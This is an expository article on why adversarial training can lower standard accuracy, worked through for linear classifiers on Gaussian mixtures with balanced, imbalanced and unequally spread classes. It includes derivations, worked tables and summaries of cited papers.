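# Why adversarial training can cost standard accuracy: linear classifiers on Gaussian mixtures

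## Two Gaussian classes, a linear classifier and an adversary

Adversarial training helps a machine-learning classifier withstand small, deliberately chosen changes to its inputs. A classifier is a rule that assigns a label, such as "cat" or "dog", to an input, such as an image. Changes too small for a person to notice can make an otherwise accurate image classifier fail. Ordinary training fits the classifier to examples as they are. Adversarial training alters each example, within a fixed limit, in whatever way most worsens the current classifier's performance, and fits the classifier to the altered examples. The resulting models tend to do worse on unaltered inputs than ordinarily trained models.

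*The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban, 2021) separates two possible reasons for the drop in standard accuracy. The training procedure may miss the best classifier, in which case a better procedure or more data would help. Or the data may be such that no single classifier is best both with and without an attack, in which case neither would help. It is hard to tell which reason applies to photographs, because we have no formula for their distribution. Theorists therefore study data simple enough for exact calculation, usually a mixture of two Gaussians.

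### The data and the two accuracies

Let the label y be +1 or −1, each with probability one half. The input x is a list of d numbers, called features. Given y, x is drawn from a normal distribution with mean yμ and covariance matrix Σ. The two classes form clouds of identical shape, one centred at +μ and the other at −μ. Σ determines how much each feature varies and which features vary together, and so sets the shape of the clouds. When Σ = σ²I, the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so the clouds are round.

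A linear classifier computes w·x + b and outputs +1 if the result is positive and −1 if it is negative. Its boundary is flat, forming a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. The vector w is perpendicular to the boundary and sets its direction, while b sets the threshold, which is where the boundary sits along w. Multiplying w and b by the same positive number doesn't change the classifier's output.

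Standard accuracy is the share of new, unaltered inputs that a classifier classifies correctly. The Bayes classifier has the highest standard accuracy possible for a given distribution. For this mixture it is linear, with w = Σ⁻¹μ and b = 0, and is also called Fisher's linear discriminant.

An adversary sees the input x, its label y and the classifier, and can add to x any perturbation δ of size at most ε, the perturbation budget. For an ℓ2 adversary, size means the Euclidean length of δ. An ℓ∞ adversary can change every feature by up to ε, so the Euclidean length of δ can be as large as ε√d. The adversary changes test inputs but not the training data. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the classifier assigns to their original label y under every allowed perturbation, and the robust-optimal classifier maximizes this share. A perturbation of zero is always allowed, so a classifier's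 robust accuracy can't exceed its standard accuracy.

### How an attack lowers the margin

The margin of an input is y(w·x + b), positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong. A perturbation δ changes the margin by y(w·δ), and the adversary wants that change to be as negative as possible. An ℓ2 adversary does best by pushing the input straight at the boundary, with δ = −yεw/‖w‖₂, which lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₂. An ℓ∞ adversary moves each feature by the full ε in whichever direction hurts. The losses then add up across features to ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|), or ε‖w‖₁. For a general norm,

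worst-case margin = y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖∗

where ‖w‖∗, the dual norm of w, is the largest value that w·z can take when z has size at most 1 in the adversary's norm. The dual norm measures the adversary's leverage over the classifier. It is the ℓ2 norm of w for an ℓ2 adversary and the ℓ1 norm for an ℓ∞ adversary, and the difference can be large. If w has length 1 and spreads its weight evenly over 10,000 features, its ℓ2 norm is 1 and its ℓ1 norm is 100.

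The subtracted term does not depend on x. Against a linear classifier, every input of a class has the same worst perturbation, so the attack shifts the whole class distribution towards the decision boundary.

The formula also removes a compute-intensive search from adversarial training. With a neural network, each training step searches for a damaging perturbation by making many small changes to the input. For a linear classifier, the formula gives the worst-case margin directly, so adversarial training just minimises the average of L(y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖∗), where the loss L decreases as the margin grows.

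### Two signal-to-noise ratios

Set b = 0. The margin is then y(w·x), which is w·μ plus a normal noise term with variance wᵀΣw. Its distribution is the same in both classes, because flipping the sign of symmetric noise changes nothing. The classifier is right when a normal variable with this mean and variance comes out positive. Writing Φ(t) for the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t,

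standard accuracy = Φ( w·μ / √(wᵀΣw) )

robust accuracy = Φ( (w·μ − ε‖w‖∗) / √(wᵀΣw) )

The fraction in the upper line is the classifier's signal-to-noise ratio, and the fraction in the lower line is its attacked signal-to-noise ratio. A ratio of 0 means 50% accuracy, a ratio of 1 about 84%, and a ratio of 2 about 97.7%. In *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020) measure how hard a distribution is to classify, without and with an attack, by doubling the best value of each ratio that the distribution allows.

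A non-zero b would raise the accuracy on one class and lower it on the other. As long as the attacked ratio is positive, the loss outweighs the gain, because the normal density is higher on the side where the losses fall. So zero is the best threshold for balanced classes, under attack or not. (When one class is more common, the threshold slides, and the amount depends on ε.)

The only remaining choice is the direction w. Without an attack, the Bayes direction Σ⁻¹μ gives the highest ratio, √(μᵀΣ⁻¹μ). An attack lowers the ratio for each direction by an amount that depends on how far the adversary can shift the classifier's score. If a nearby direction has a slightly lower ratio without an attack but lets the adversary shift the score much less, the robust-optimal boundary moves there, and standard accuracy falls.

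### The best defence: classify the shifted clouds

We can find the robust-optimal direction by rewriting ε‖w‖∗ as a maximum. By the definition of the dual norm, it is the largest value of w·(εz) over all z in the unit ball of the adversary's norm. The numerator of the attacked ratio is therefore the smallest value of w·(μ − εz) over the same z. The defender chooses w to maximize the ratio, while the adversary chooses z to minimize it.

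Rescaling w does not affect the ratio, so fix the scale by requiring wᵀΣw = 1. The problem becomes a game with payoff w·(μ − εz). Following Dan and colleagues, Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues loosen the constraint to wᵀΣw ≤ 1, which makes the defender's set of options convex. Von Neumann's minimax theorem then allows the two players to move in either order without changing the value. Let the adversary commit to z first. The defender now faces an ordinary classification problem with means ±(μ − εz), and the best reply is that problem's Bayes direction, Σ⁻¹(μ − εz). The resulting ratio is

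√( (μ − εz)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ − εz) )

This is the distance from the shifted mean to the midpoint between the classes, measured in units of the noise: a centimetre in a quiet direction counts for more than a centimetre in a noisy one. Call it the Σ⁻¹-distance. The adversary picks the z in the unit ball that makes it smallest. With z∗ for that choice, the robust-optimal classifier has

w = Σ⁻¹(μ − εz∗)

and its robust accuracy is Φ of the remaining distance. In words, the adversary drags each class mean towards the other by εz∗, and the defender uses the Bayes classifier for the clouds where they end up. If ε is at least as large as the size of μ in the adversary's norm, the adversary can drag both means to the origin. The clouds then coincide, and no rule beats a coin toss.

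In a small example of the formula, two uncorrelated features have unit variance and means μ = (2, 1), and an ℓ∞ adversary has budget ε = 0.5. The adversary subtracts the full budget from both features, so z∗ = (1, 1) and the shifted mean is (1.5, 0.5). The Bayes direction is (2, 1), while the robust-optimal direction is (1.5, 0.5), which is closer to the axis of the stronger feature.

| Classifier | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
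|---|---|---|
| Bayes, w = (2, 1) | 98.73% | 94.12% |
| Robust-optimal, w = (1.5, 0.5) | 98.66% | 94.31% |

The robust-optimal rule has 0.07 percentage points less standard accuracy than the standard-optimal rule and 0.19 points more robust accuracy. The trade-off is steeper when the adversary's budget is larger or the features differ more. An ℓ∞ adversary with a large enough budget can completely remove the class signal from a weak feature.

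### Why no other classifier does better

So far we have compared only linear classifiers. A neural network can draw a curved boundary, but for this mixture no curved boundary resists attack better than the best linear one. Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues give a short proof, following Dan and colleagues.

Suppose an adversary subtracts εz∗ from every input of the positive class and adds εz∗ to every input of the negative class. This attack is allowed because the size of εz∗ is at most ε. The perturbed inputs follow a Gaussian mixture with means ±(μ − εz∗), so any classifier's error on them is at least that of the Bayes classifier for this mixture, which is 1 − Φ(Σ⁻¹-distance of the shifted mean). An adversary free to choose a different perturbation for each input can do at least as much harm, so every classifier's robust error is at least this large.

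The linear rule w = Σ⁻¹(μ − εz∗) attains this lower bound on robust error. Since z∗ minimises the squared Σ⁻¹-distance over the unit ball, moving from z∗ to any other point z of the ball cannot reduce it. The gradient of the squared distance at z∗ is −2εw, so w·(z − z∗) ≤ 0 for every such z. Therefore z∗ maximises w·z over the ball, and w·z∗ = ‖w‖∗. The fixed shift is thus already the worst attack on this rule, and the adversary cannot increase the error by choosing a different perturbation for each input.

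*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) reached the same conclusion earlier by pairing inputs. If one input from each class can be moved, within the budget, to the same point, the classifier must fail on one of the two, whatever label it gives that point. So if a fraction p of the positive class can be matched in this way with an equal share of the negative class, no classifier can have a robust error below p/2. Finding the best matching is an optimal transport problem, which means finding how to move one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible. For Gaussian clouds, Bhagoji and colleagues use a matching they call "translate and pair in place", which slides the clouds towards each other by εz and then pairs up the mass where they overlap. With the best z, the bound equals the robust error of the best linear rule. They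 also prove that, under mild technical conditions, the best matching gives the exact minimum robust error for any pair of class distributions.

The optimum over all classifiers is linear, so any accuracy the robust-optimal rule loses here is not due to using too simple a model. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2022) emphasize in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* that any trade-off in their Gaussian models persists regardless of the training method, the amount of computation and data, or the family of classifiers.

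In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) allow very flexible classifiers and general distributions. They prove that robust classifiers stay within a distance of order ε or √ε of the Bayes classifier, depending on how regular the Bayes classifier is. They contrast this with earlier results on the incompatibility of robustness and accuracy for simple families of rules. The two positions are compatible because their bound limits how far the boundary can move when ε is small, but does not rule out movement. In the two-feature example above, the boundary moves even though every classifier was eligible.

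### Training with a loss instead of counting errors

The optimality results concern robust accuracy, which is measured by counting errors. Training programs almost never minimise this count directly, because it jumps as inputs cross the boundary and has no useful gradient. They instead minimise a smooth substitute such as the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m)) for a margin m. In principle, minimising the substitute could produce a different boundary, and then the theory of optimal classifiers would be of little use for understanding adversarial training.

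For balanced classes and no bias term, minimizing the expected value of a decreasing loss L under attack also gives the robust-optimal direction. Let s = √(wᵀΣw) be the standard deviation of the margin and ρ the attacked signal-to-noise ratio. The worst-case margin is normal with mean sρ and standard deviation s, so it can be written as s(ρ + G), where G is a standard normal variable. The expected loss under attack is the average of L(s(ρ + G)). For fixed s, raising ρ increases every possible value of the margin, which lowers the average loss because L is decreasing. At any given scale, the best direction is therefore the one with the highest attacked ratio, which is the robust-optimal direction. Changing the loss changes the scale s that training settles on, but scale does not affect a linear classifier's predictions.

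The argument requires the loss to have a minimum at some non-zero, finite s. The logistic loss has one whenever some direction gives a positive attacked ratio. Increasing s from zero lowers the loss at first, but a very large s makes the loss very large because some inputs always lie on the wrong side. The argument also requires that scale and direction can be chosen independently, which a cap on the weights can prevent. Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues work out such a case with the linear loss, which is minus the margin and has no minimum unless w is constrained. If the cap is on the ℓ1 norm of w, training puts all the weight on a feature with the largest mean. If the cap is on the largest single weight, training gives full weight to every feature with a mean above ε. The two caps lead to different directions with the same data and the same decreasing loss, because they measure the size of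 w without regard to the noise.

The agreement is less certain outside this setting. Dobriban and colleagues find broad conditions under which minimising a convex loss over linear rules also minimises robust error, but they cite other work showing that this doesn't hold in general. When the classes are unequal, for instance, the error also depends on the threshold, so raising one ratio is no longer enough to minimise it.

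### Round clouds and an ℓ2 adversary: no accuracy lost

In the simplest case, adversarial training does not reduce standard accuracy. Suppose the classes are balanced, their shared covariance is Σ = σ²I, and the adversary has an ℓ2 budget ε smaller than ‖μ‖₂. The Σ⁻¹-distance is then ordinary distance divided by σ, so the adversary's best shift is along the line between the means, with z∗ = μ/‖μ‖₂. The shifted mean, μ(1 − ε/‖μ‖₂), is shorter than μ but has the same direction. The Bayes and robust-optimal classifiers are therefore the same, with a boundary halfway between the means and perpendicular to the line that joins them.

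Dobriban and colleagues give a third, geometric proof of this case, which shows why the flat boundary needs no adjustment. Under an ℓ2 attack, the set of inputs that a classifier gets wrong expands by ε in every direction. Among all regions with a given probability under a spherical Gaussian, a half-space (everything on one side of a flat surface) gains the least probability from this expansion. So for any classifier, there is a linear one with its boundary perpendicular to μ whose standard and robust errors are both at least as low. With balanced classes, the same threshold minimizes both errors.

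With ‖μ‖₂ = 2, σ = 1 and ε = 0.5, the classifier's standard accuracy is Φ(2), or 97.7%, and its robust accuracy is Φ(1.5), or 93.3%. The 4.4-point difference is the accuracy that one fixed classifier loses under attack. Robustness reduces standard accuracy only if the robust-optimal classifier gets fewer unaltered inputs right than the Bayes classifier does, and here both get 97.7%. With unlimited data, adversarial training in this setting would therefore not reduce standard accuracy.

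The literature does not always distinguish a loss of standard accuracy from the harm an attack does to the best available classifier. Dan and colleagues compare the best error with and without an ℓ2 attack on spherical Gaussian classes. When the classes are far apart, the attack multiplies the smallest achievable error by roughly e^(ε‖μ‖₂ − ε²/2) at σ = 1. This factor is modest while ε is below about 1/‖μ‖₂ and enormous when both ε and ‖μ‖₂ are large. The same classifier is optimal at every ε, so only its error under attack grows and its standard accuracy does not change, although Dan and colleagues describe the example as showing "a clear tradeoff" between robustness and optimal accuracy.

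A slightly altered version of their example shows how poorly standard accuracy alone can predict robust accuracy. Let the classes be spherical Gaussians with unit variance, and let each of the d features have mean 6/√d. The Bayes classifier weights all features equally, its signal-to-noise ratio is 6, and it errs on about one in a billion inputs. An ℓ∞ adversary with budget 5/√d takes the same amount from every feature, so equal weights remain best. The ratio under attack is 6 − 5 = 1, and robust accuracy is 84%. If the budget rises to 6/√d, as in the original example, robust accuracy falls to 50%. Up to that budget, the best defence gives up no standard accuracy. Now suppose instead that the whole signal is in a single feature with mean 6. Standard accuracy is the same, but the adversary with budget 6/√d can reduce the ratio by only 6/√d, which is negligible when d is large.

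Round clouds are not the only ones with a zero cost. Bhagoji and colleagues observe that if the adversary's ball has the same shape as the noise, so that directions with more noise also have proportionally more budget, one classifier is optimal at every budget. They trace the trade-off to a mismatch between these two shapes. A mismatch is necessary for a trade-off, but it is not quite enough. For an ℓ2 adversary the best shift satisfies z∗ = w/‖w‖₂, and putting this into the shifted-means formula gives

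w = (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, with τ = ε/‖w‖₂

*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) uses this form as the target that a single pretrained model should reach on new classification tasks, given only clean examples of each task. In this form, an attack has the same effect on the best direction as extra noise of variance τ in every feature. If the line between the means lies along a principal axis of the clouds, the extra noise does not change the direction, even when the clouds are long and thin. Otherwise the boundary turns, and Kumano shows that this lowers standard accuracy for every positive budget. For an ℓ∞ adversary and round clouds, the corresponding condition in Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues is that all features with any signal have means of equal size, and that ε does not exceed that size. They consider this much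 symmetry implausible in practice.

### Known distributions and limited data

Every accuracy so far is a population result, which assumes that the defender knows μ and Σ exactly, as if from unlimited data. A real defender must estimate them from n labelled examples, which adds error. Dan and colleagues measure this error for a simple method that estimates μ and Σ from the sample, computes the adversary's best shift for those estimates, and uses the formula for w. The robust error in excess of the optimum shrinks in proportion to d/n, and they prove that no method can do essentially better across all distributions of the same difficulty. This excess error vanishes with more data, but any gap between the Bayes and robust-optimal classifiers remains.

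Robust learning can need many more examples than standard learning. The best-known demonstration, *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), uses spherical Gaussian classes with means of length √d, far enough apart that one labelled example can suffice for low standard error. An ℓ∞ adversary defeats a classifier learned from one example. This result concerns sample size and would hold even if the optimal standard and robust classifiers were identical.

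Both effects can appear in one experiment. The 2018 paper's classifier sets w to the average of yx over the training examples. Dan and colleagues compared it with their own method on mixtures with 50 features, one with a strong signal and 49 with means of exactly 0.1, against an ℓ∞ adversary with ε = 0.1. As the number of examples rose from 50 to 12,800, the averaging rule's excess robust error levelled off above zero. The average converges to μ, which is the Bayes direction for spherical Gaussians, but the robust-optimal direction in this mixture gives no weight to the 49 features that the adversary can cancel.

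## Classes of unequal size: the boundary slides toward the rarer class

With round clouds, an ℓ2 adversary and equally common classes, the same boundary is best with and without an attack, so robustness doesn't reduce standard accuracy. When one class is more common, an attack leaves the best direction unchanged but moves the best threshold towards the rarer class, which lowers standard accuracy. Dobriban and colleagues, who worked out this case, note that real datasets are often imbalanced and that, to their knowledge, nobody had previously shown a trade-off due to class imbalance.

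The positive class is now the rare one, with share π, and both classes still have variance 1 in every direction. Only an input's position along the line through the two means matters. This position is t = x·μ/‖μ‖, where ‖·‖ is Euclidean length throughout. The rare class is centred at t = ‖μ‖ and the common class at t = −‖μ‖. A classifier with threshold c predicts the rare class when t > c, so a threshold of zero puts the boundary halfway between the means.

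### Why an attack moves the threshold

The Bayes classifier combines what it knows before seeing the input with what the input's position adds. Before seeing the input, the log-odds in favour of the common class are q = ln((1 − π)/π), which is zero for equal shares. An input at position t adds 2‖μ‖t to the log-odds in favour of the rare class. The classifier should therefore predict the rare class when 2‖μ‖t exceeds q, which gives

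Bayes threshold = q / (2‖μ‖)

Under attack, the adversary drags each cloud towards the other by ε, as in the balanced case, and the class shares stay as they were. Dobriban and colleagues prove that for ε below ‖μ‖ the robust-optimal classifier is the Bayes classifier for the same classes with the mean μ shrunk by the factor 1 − ε/‖μ‖. Its threshold is

robust-optimal threshold = q / (2(‖μ‖ − ε))

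or the Bayes threshold divided by 1 − ε/‖μ‖. A unit of distance along the line now carries less evidence about the class, so an input must lie further towards the rare side before its position outweighs the prior odds. The attack has the same effect on the boundary as a more lopsided class ratio. If ε is half of ‖μ‖, the log-odds double, and a defender facing a ratio of 4 to 1 should use the boundary that would be best, without an attack, for a ratio of 16 to 1. Once ε reaches ‖μ‖, the best defence is to ignore the input and always guess the common class.

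### A worked example

Dobriban and colleagues illustrate the theorem with ‖μ‖ = 1, a rare class that makes up 20% of inputs, and ε = 0.5. Here q = ln 4 ≈ 1.39, so the Bayes threshold is 0.69 and the robust-optimal threshold is 1.39. The table gives the errors at these thresholds and a few others.

| Threshold c | Standard error | Robust error | Rare-class accuracy, unaltered inputs | Common-class accuracy, unaltered inputs |
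|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (midpoint) | 15.9% | 30.9% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.69 (Bayes) | 11.2% | 20.8% | 62.1% | 95.5% |
| 1.00 | 11.8% | 19.2% | 50.0% | 97.7% |
| 1.39 (robust-optimal) | 13.7% | 18.6% | 35.0% | 99.1% |
| 2.00 | 16.9% | 19.2% | 15.9% | 99.9% |
| Always guess the common class | 20.0% | 20.0% | 0% | 100% |

Under attack, the Bayes classifier does worse than always guessing the common class. Its robust error is 20.8%, while the constant guess has an error of 20% with or without an attack, because it doesn't depend on the input. The robust-optimal classifier improves on the constant guess by only 1.4 percentage points.

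A threshold of 0.69 is too low under attack. The adversary can just barely push rare inputs at 1.19 and common inputs at 0.19 to this threshold, and the common inputs there are twice as dense as the rare ones. Raising the threshold slightly therefore prevents two errors on common inputs for every error it adds on rare inputs. Raising it further keeps reducing the total error under attack until the threshold reaches 1.39, where the densities of the common and rare inputs just within the adversary's reach are equal.

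Random noise in the training inputs also makes position less informative, and some defences rely on it. Dobriban and colleagues calculate how much noise would lower the signal-to-noise ratio as far as the attack does. In this example, the added noise would need a variance of 3. But ordinary training on inputs that noisy would put the threshold at 2.77, while the correct threshold under the attack is 1.39. Added noise of variance 1 would give the correct threshold.

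### The Pareto frontier

A defender who cares about both errors can choose a threshold between the two optima. Raising the threshold from 0.69 to 1.39 lowers the robust error and raises the standard error. Plotted with robust error on the horizontal axis and standard error on the vertical axis, these thresholds form a curve called the Pareto frontier. No classifier can improve on a point of this curve in one error without doing worse in the other. At any threshold outside the range from 0.69 to 1.39, a small move back towards the range lowers both errors.

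Moving the threshold from 0.69 to 1.00 lowers the robust error by 1.7 points and raises the standard error by 0.6. Moving it on to 1.39 lowers the robust error by only another 0.6 points and raises the standard error by another 1.9. Each error is nearly flat around its own minimum, so the first small step away from the Bayes threshold adds almost no standard error, and the last small step towards the robust-optimal threshold removes almost no robust error. A defender can choose a threshold by minimising a weighted sum of the two errors. Dobriban and colleagues show that the best threshold for such a sum is unique, though in general it has no closed formula.

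### Why a curved boundary cannot beat the frontier

The fixed-shift argument from the balanced case also works for unequal classes, and Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues write it out. It proves that no classifier has a lower robust error than the best linear one, but leaves open whether a curved boundary could match a linear rule's robust error and have a lower standard error. Dobriban and colleagues rule this out by showing that, for any classifier, some linear classifier has standard and robust errors that are no higher.

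For any classifier, let A be the region where it predicts the common class and B the region where it predicts the rare class. Without an attack, it misclassifies rare-class inputs in A and common-class inputs in B. Under attack, it also misclassifies rare-class inputs within ε of A and common-class inputs within ε of B.

We replace A with a half-space A′, the set of all points with t below a threshold chosen so that A′ contains the same share of the rare cloud as A. This leaves the standard error on the rare class unchanged. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, the half-space result used in the balanced proof, A′ gains the least probability of all sets with that share when expanded by ε, so the robust error on the rare class cannot rise. We then replace B in the same way with B′, a half-space on the opposite side that contains the same share of the common cloud as B.

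The new regions define a classifier only if they leave no gap between them. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about the most powerful statistical tests, the half-space A′ contains the largest share of the common cloud among all regions with the same share of the rare cloud. So A′ contains at least as much of the common cloud as A did, and B′ contains exactly as much as B did. Since A and B together contained the whole common cloud, the shares in A′ and B′ add up to at least 100%. This is impossible if there is a gap, so the half-spaces meet or overlap. A threshold anywhere in the overlap trims both regions, which can only remove errors.

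The resulting linear classifier does at least as well as the original on each class, with and without an attack. The construction doesn't use ε, so this holds for the same classifier at every attack budget.

Dobriban and colleagues go further and argue that even an approximately optimal classifier must be nearly linear. Their theorem covers one-dimensional data and decision regions made of intervals. It bounds how much these regions can differ from half-lines in terms of the gap between the classifier's robust error and the standard Bayes error. Even the best linear rule has a gap, roughly proportional to ε when ε is small, so the bound alone does not prove that near-optimal classifiers are close to linear.

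### The rare class bears the loss

In the worked example, overall standard accuracy falls from 88.8% to 86.3%. Accuracy on the rare class falls from 62% to 35%, while accuracy on the common class rises by almost 4 points. If the rare class consists of cases of disease or fraud, the robust-optimal classifier misses nearly two thirds of them even when nobody is attacking.

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity*, prove that this pattern holds for any shared covariance and for a wide family of norms, including ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Let s be the robust-optimal classifier's signal-to-noise ratio and ρ its attacked signal-to-noise ratio. In this notation, their formulas for the standard error on each class are

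rare-class error = Φ(−s + q/(2ρ))

common-class error = Φ(−s − q/(2ρ))

The same formulas give the Bayes classifier's errors, with its own signal-to-noise ratio in place of both s and ρ. If switching to the robust-optimal classifier turns the boundary, s falls, which raises the error on both classes. The attacked ratio ρ is also lower than the Bayes classifier's ratio, so the term with q grows, raising the error on the rare class and lowering it on the common class. With round clouds and an ℓ2 adversary, the boundary doesn't turn, so the errors change only through ρ. Hu and colleagues prove that with unequal shares, the robust-optimal classifier always has a larger accuracy gap between the classes than the Bayes classifier. In the worked example, the gap grows from 33 points to 64.

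In their own example, the common class outnumbers the rare one by about 7.4 to 1, and an ℓ∞ adversary has a budget of 0.75. The inputs have 52 features with unit variance, 4 with mean 1 and 48 with mean 0.5. The Bayes classifier errs on fewer than one in a thousand inputs of either class. The robust-optimal classifier is just as reliable on the common class but gets half of the rare class wrong. If the classes were equally common, its error would be 2.3% on each, so most of the rare class's error comes from the imbalance.

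These losses depend on counting every error equally, whichever class it comes from. The defender could instead average the two classes' error rates, which gives the classes equal weight regardless of size. The log-odds term then disappears, and for round clouds the midpoint is the best threshold with or without an ℓ2 attack. By this measure, robustness again requires no loss of accuracy, but in the worked example the midpoint has a higher overall error than the Bayes classifier both with and without an attack. Hu and colleagues find that class imbalance affects the accuracy gap in a fundamentally different way when the noise is heavy-tailed rather than Gaussian, meaning that extreme values are much more common.

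### When imbalance raises the standard error

Imbalance usually makes classification easier. If 90% of inputs belong to one class, always guessing that class is right 90% of the time. For fixed Gaussians, the Bayes error is highest when the classes are equally common and falls as either becomes rarer.

Standard error is usually highest when the classes have equal shares, but Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues found that equal shares are a local minimum for the robust-optimal classifier when the adversary's budget is large enough. As the shares become unequal in either direction, the standard error rises to a peak, then falls as the rarer class disappears. In one of their examples, three features have means 1.5, 2 and 4 and variance 3, and the adversary is ℓ∞. The standard error is highest at equal shares when the budget is 1.5, but has a peak on each side of equal shares when the budget is 2.5.

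They state the exact condition for an ℓ∞ adversary. For round clouds and an ℓ2 adversary, the corresponding condition is ε > ‖μ‖/2, and a short derivation that is not in their paper explains the factor of one half. Write m for ‖μ‖ and φ for the standard normal density. Near equal shares q is small, and the rare class has a share of about 1/2 − q/4. To second order, a classifier with a small threshold c then has

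standard error ≈ Φ(−m) + φ(m) · (mc²/2 − qc/2)

The c² term represents the increase in error from leaving the midpoint, and the qc term represents the reduction from favouring the class with more inputs. The bracket is a parabola in c that is zero at the midpoint, reaches its minimum at the Bayes threshold q/(2m), and returns to zero at q/m, twice the Bayes threshold. Any threshold beyond q/m gives a higher standard error than Φ(−m), the error at equal shares. An attack multiplies the Bayes threshold by 1/(1 − ε/m), which exceeds 2 exactly when ε is greater than m/2.

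Putting the Bayes and robust-optimal thresholds into the same expansion gives the standard accuracy lost to robustness:

loss ≈ φ(m) · q²ε² / (8m(m − ε)²)

When the classes are slightly unequal in size, the loss in standard accuracy grows with the square of the log-odds and, while the budget ε is small, roughly with the square of ε. The loss is positive for every positive ε, including values too small to produce the surprising regime.

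The worked example, with ε = 0.5 and ‖μ‖ = 1, lies on the border between the regimes. With ε raised to 0.75, both classifiers have a standard error of 15.9% when the classes are equally common. If the rare class makes up 40% of inputs, the Bayes error falls to 15.4%, but the robust-optimal classifier's standard error rises to 19.1%. That error peaks at about 23% when the rare class makes up roughly 29% of inputs. At smaller shares, the robust-optimal classifier nearly always predicts the common class, so its error is close to the rare class's share and shrinks with it.

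### Which training losses find the threshold

With unequal classes, adversarial training must find the right threshold as well as the right direction. Dobriban and colleagues state that training with any convex, strictly decreasing loss gives the best direction and a threshold of zero, whatever the class shares. But when the shares differ, the robust-optimal classifier has a nonzero threshold, so training cannot give both the optimal classifier and a threshold of zero. In their proof, they apply Jensen's inequality as if the labels +1 and −1 averaged to zero, which is true only for equal shares. They acknowledge at the end of the proof that minimising a substitute loss does not in general minimise the robust error unless the classes are balanced.

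The effect of unequal classes depends on the loss, as a direct calculation (again not in their paper) shows. Minimizing the logistic loss gives the robust-optimal threshold at any class ratio. For a fixed scale and bias, turning w towards the direction of μ raises the worst-case margins and so lowers the loss. With w along μ, the problem is ordinary logistic regression on the shifted clouds. The ideal score is then the log-odds of the two classes, 2(‖μ‖ − ε)t − q, which a linear classifier can match exactly and which changes sign at the robust-optimal threshold. The ideal score for the exponential loss, e^(−margin), is half the log-odds, so the threshold is the same.

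The hinge loss, which support vector machines use, is zero when the margin is at least 1 and otherwise equals 1 minus the margin. The score that minimizes it jumps between −1 and +1. No linear function of the input can match that jump, so training with the hinge loss need not give the right threshold. In the worked example, adversarial training with this loss sets w to zero, and the classifier always guesses the common class. A constant score of −1 has a loss of 0 on each common input and 2 on each rare input, for an average of 0.4. Any nonzero w lowers the loss on some rare inputs but raises it on some common ones, and the attack brings the clouds so close together that the average loss rises. The standard error is then 20%, compared with 13.7% for the robust-optimal classifier. Without an attack, training with the hinge loss on the same data does not set w to zero.

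## Classes of unequal spread, and a third class in the middle

An attack can also move the threshold between two equally common classes if one is more spread out than the other. The threshold moves towards the spread-out class, which loses accuracy on unaltered inputs, while the compact class gains a little.

Suppose both classes are spherical Gaussians, so only an input's position t along the line through the means matters. The narrow class has mean −m and standard deviation σ. The wide class has mean m and standard deviation Kσ, with K > 1. A linear classifier with threshold c predicts the wide class when t > c. The ℓ2 adversary has a budget ε of at most m.

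### The threshold between a narrow and a wide class

Raising the threshold slightly corrects errors on narrow-class inputs and creates errors on wide-class inputs. With equal shares, the two effects balance where both classes have the same density. Taking logarithms of the two normal densities gives

(c + m)² / σ² = (c − m)² / (K²σ²) + 2 ln K

The ln K term appears because the wide class spreads the same probability over K times the distance. The equation is quadratic, and its larger solution is the best threshold:

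c = [ K√(4m² + 2(K² − 1)σ² ln K) − (K² + 1)m ] / (K² − 1)

Under attack, the classifier misclassifies a narrow-class input when t + ε > c and a wide-class input when t − ε < c. Its robust error therefore equals its standard error with both means moved inward by ε and the spreads unchanged. The robust-optimal threshold comes from the same formula with m − ε in place of m. Differentiating the formula shows that c rises as m shrinks, by at least (K − 1)/(K + 1) and at most (K² + 1)/(K² − 1) per unit of ε, so the threshold always moves towards the wide class. The direction of the boundary doesn't change, because any other direction would bring the means closer together.

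Suppose one class has mean −2 and standard deviation 1, and the other has mean 2 and standard deviation 2. The table gives the best threshold for several budgets. The class errors and the standard error are for unaltered inputs.

| Budget ε | Best threshold | Narrow-class error | Wide-class error | Standard error | Robust error at that budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.34 | 4.8% | 12.1% | 8.5% | 8.5% |
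| 0.5 | −0.08 | 2.8% | 14.9% | 8.8% | 14.6% |
| 1 | 0.24 | 1.3% | 18.9% | 10.1% | 23.0% |
| 1.5 | 0.68 | 0.4% | 25.5% | 12.9% | 32.7% |
| 2 | 1.36 | under 0.1% | 37.4% | 18.7% | 41.9% |

At ε = 1, the standard error rises by almost 7 percentage points for the wide class and falls by 3.5 for the narrow one, so the average rises by only 1.6 points.

The attack alone affects the two classes almost equally. If the threshold stays at −0.34 and ε is 1, the robust error is about 25% on each class. But, as with classes of unequal size, raising the threshold slightly protects two inputs of the denser class, here the narrow one, for each input of the wide class it exposes. Minimising the total robust error therefore creates a disparity. At the robust-optimal threshold, the robust error is 11% on the narrow class and 35% on the wide class.

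In the last row, the budget is large enough to bring the two means together. If the spreads were equal, no classifier could then do better than chance. Here the wider class still extends beyond the narrower one, and a threshold at 1.36 picks out part of its tail.

### Disparity between equally common classes

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) proved this pattern in *To be Robust or to be Fair* for d features with equal means η and an ℓ∞ adversary whose budget ε is below η. All features get equal weight, so their model reduces to the one above with m = √d·η and a budget of √d·ε. For every K above 1, the robust-optimal linear classifier has a lower standard error than the best standard classifier on the narrow class and a higher one on the wide class.

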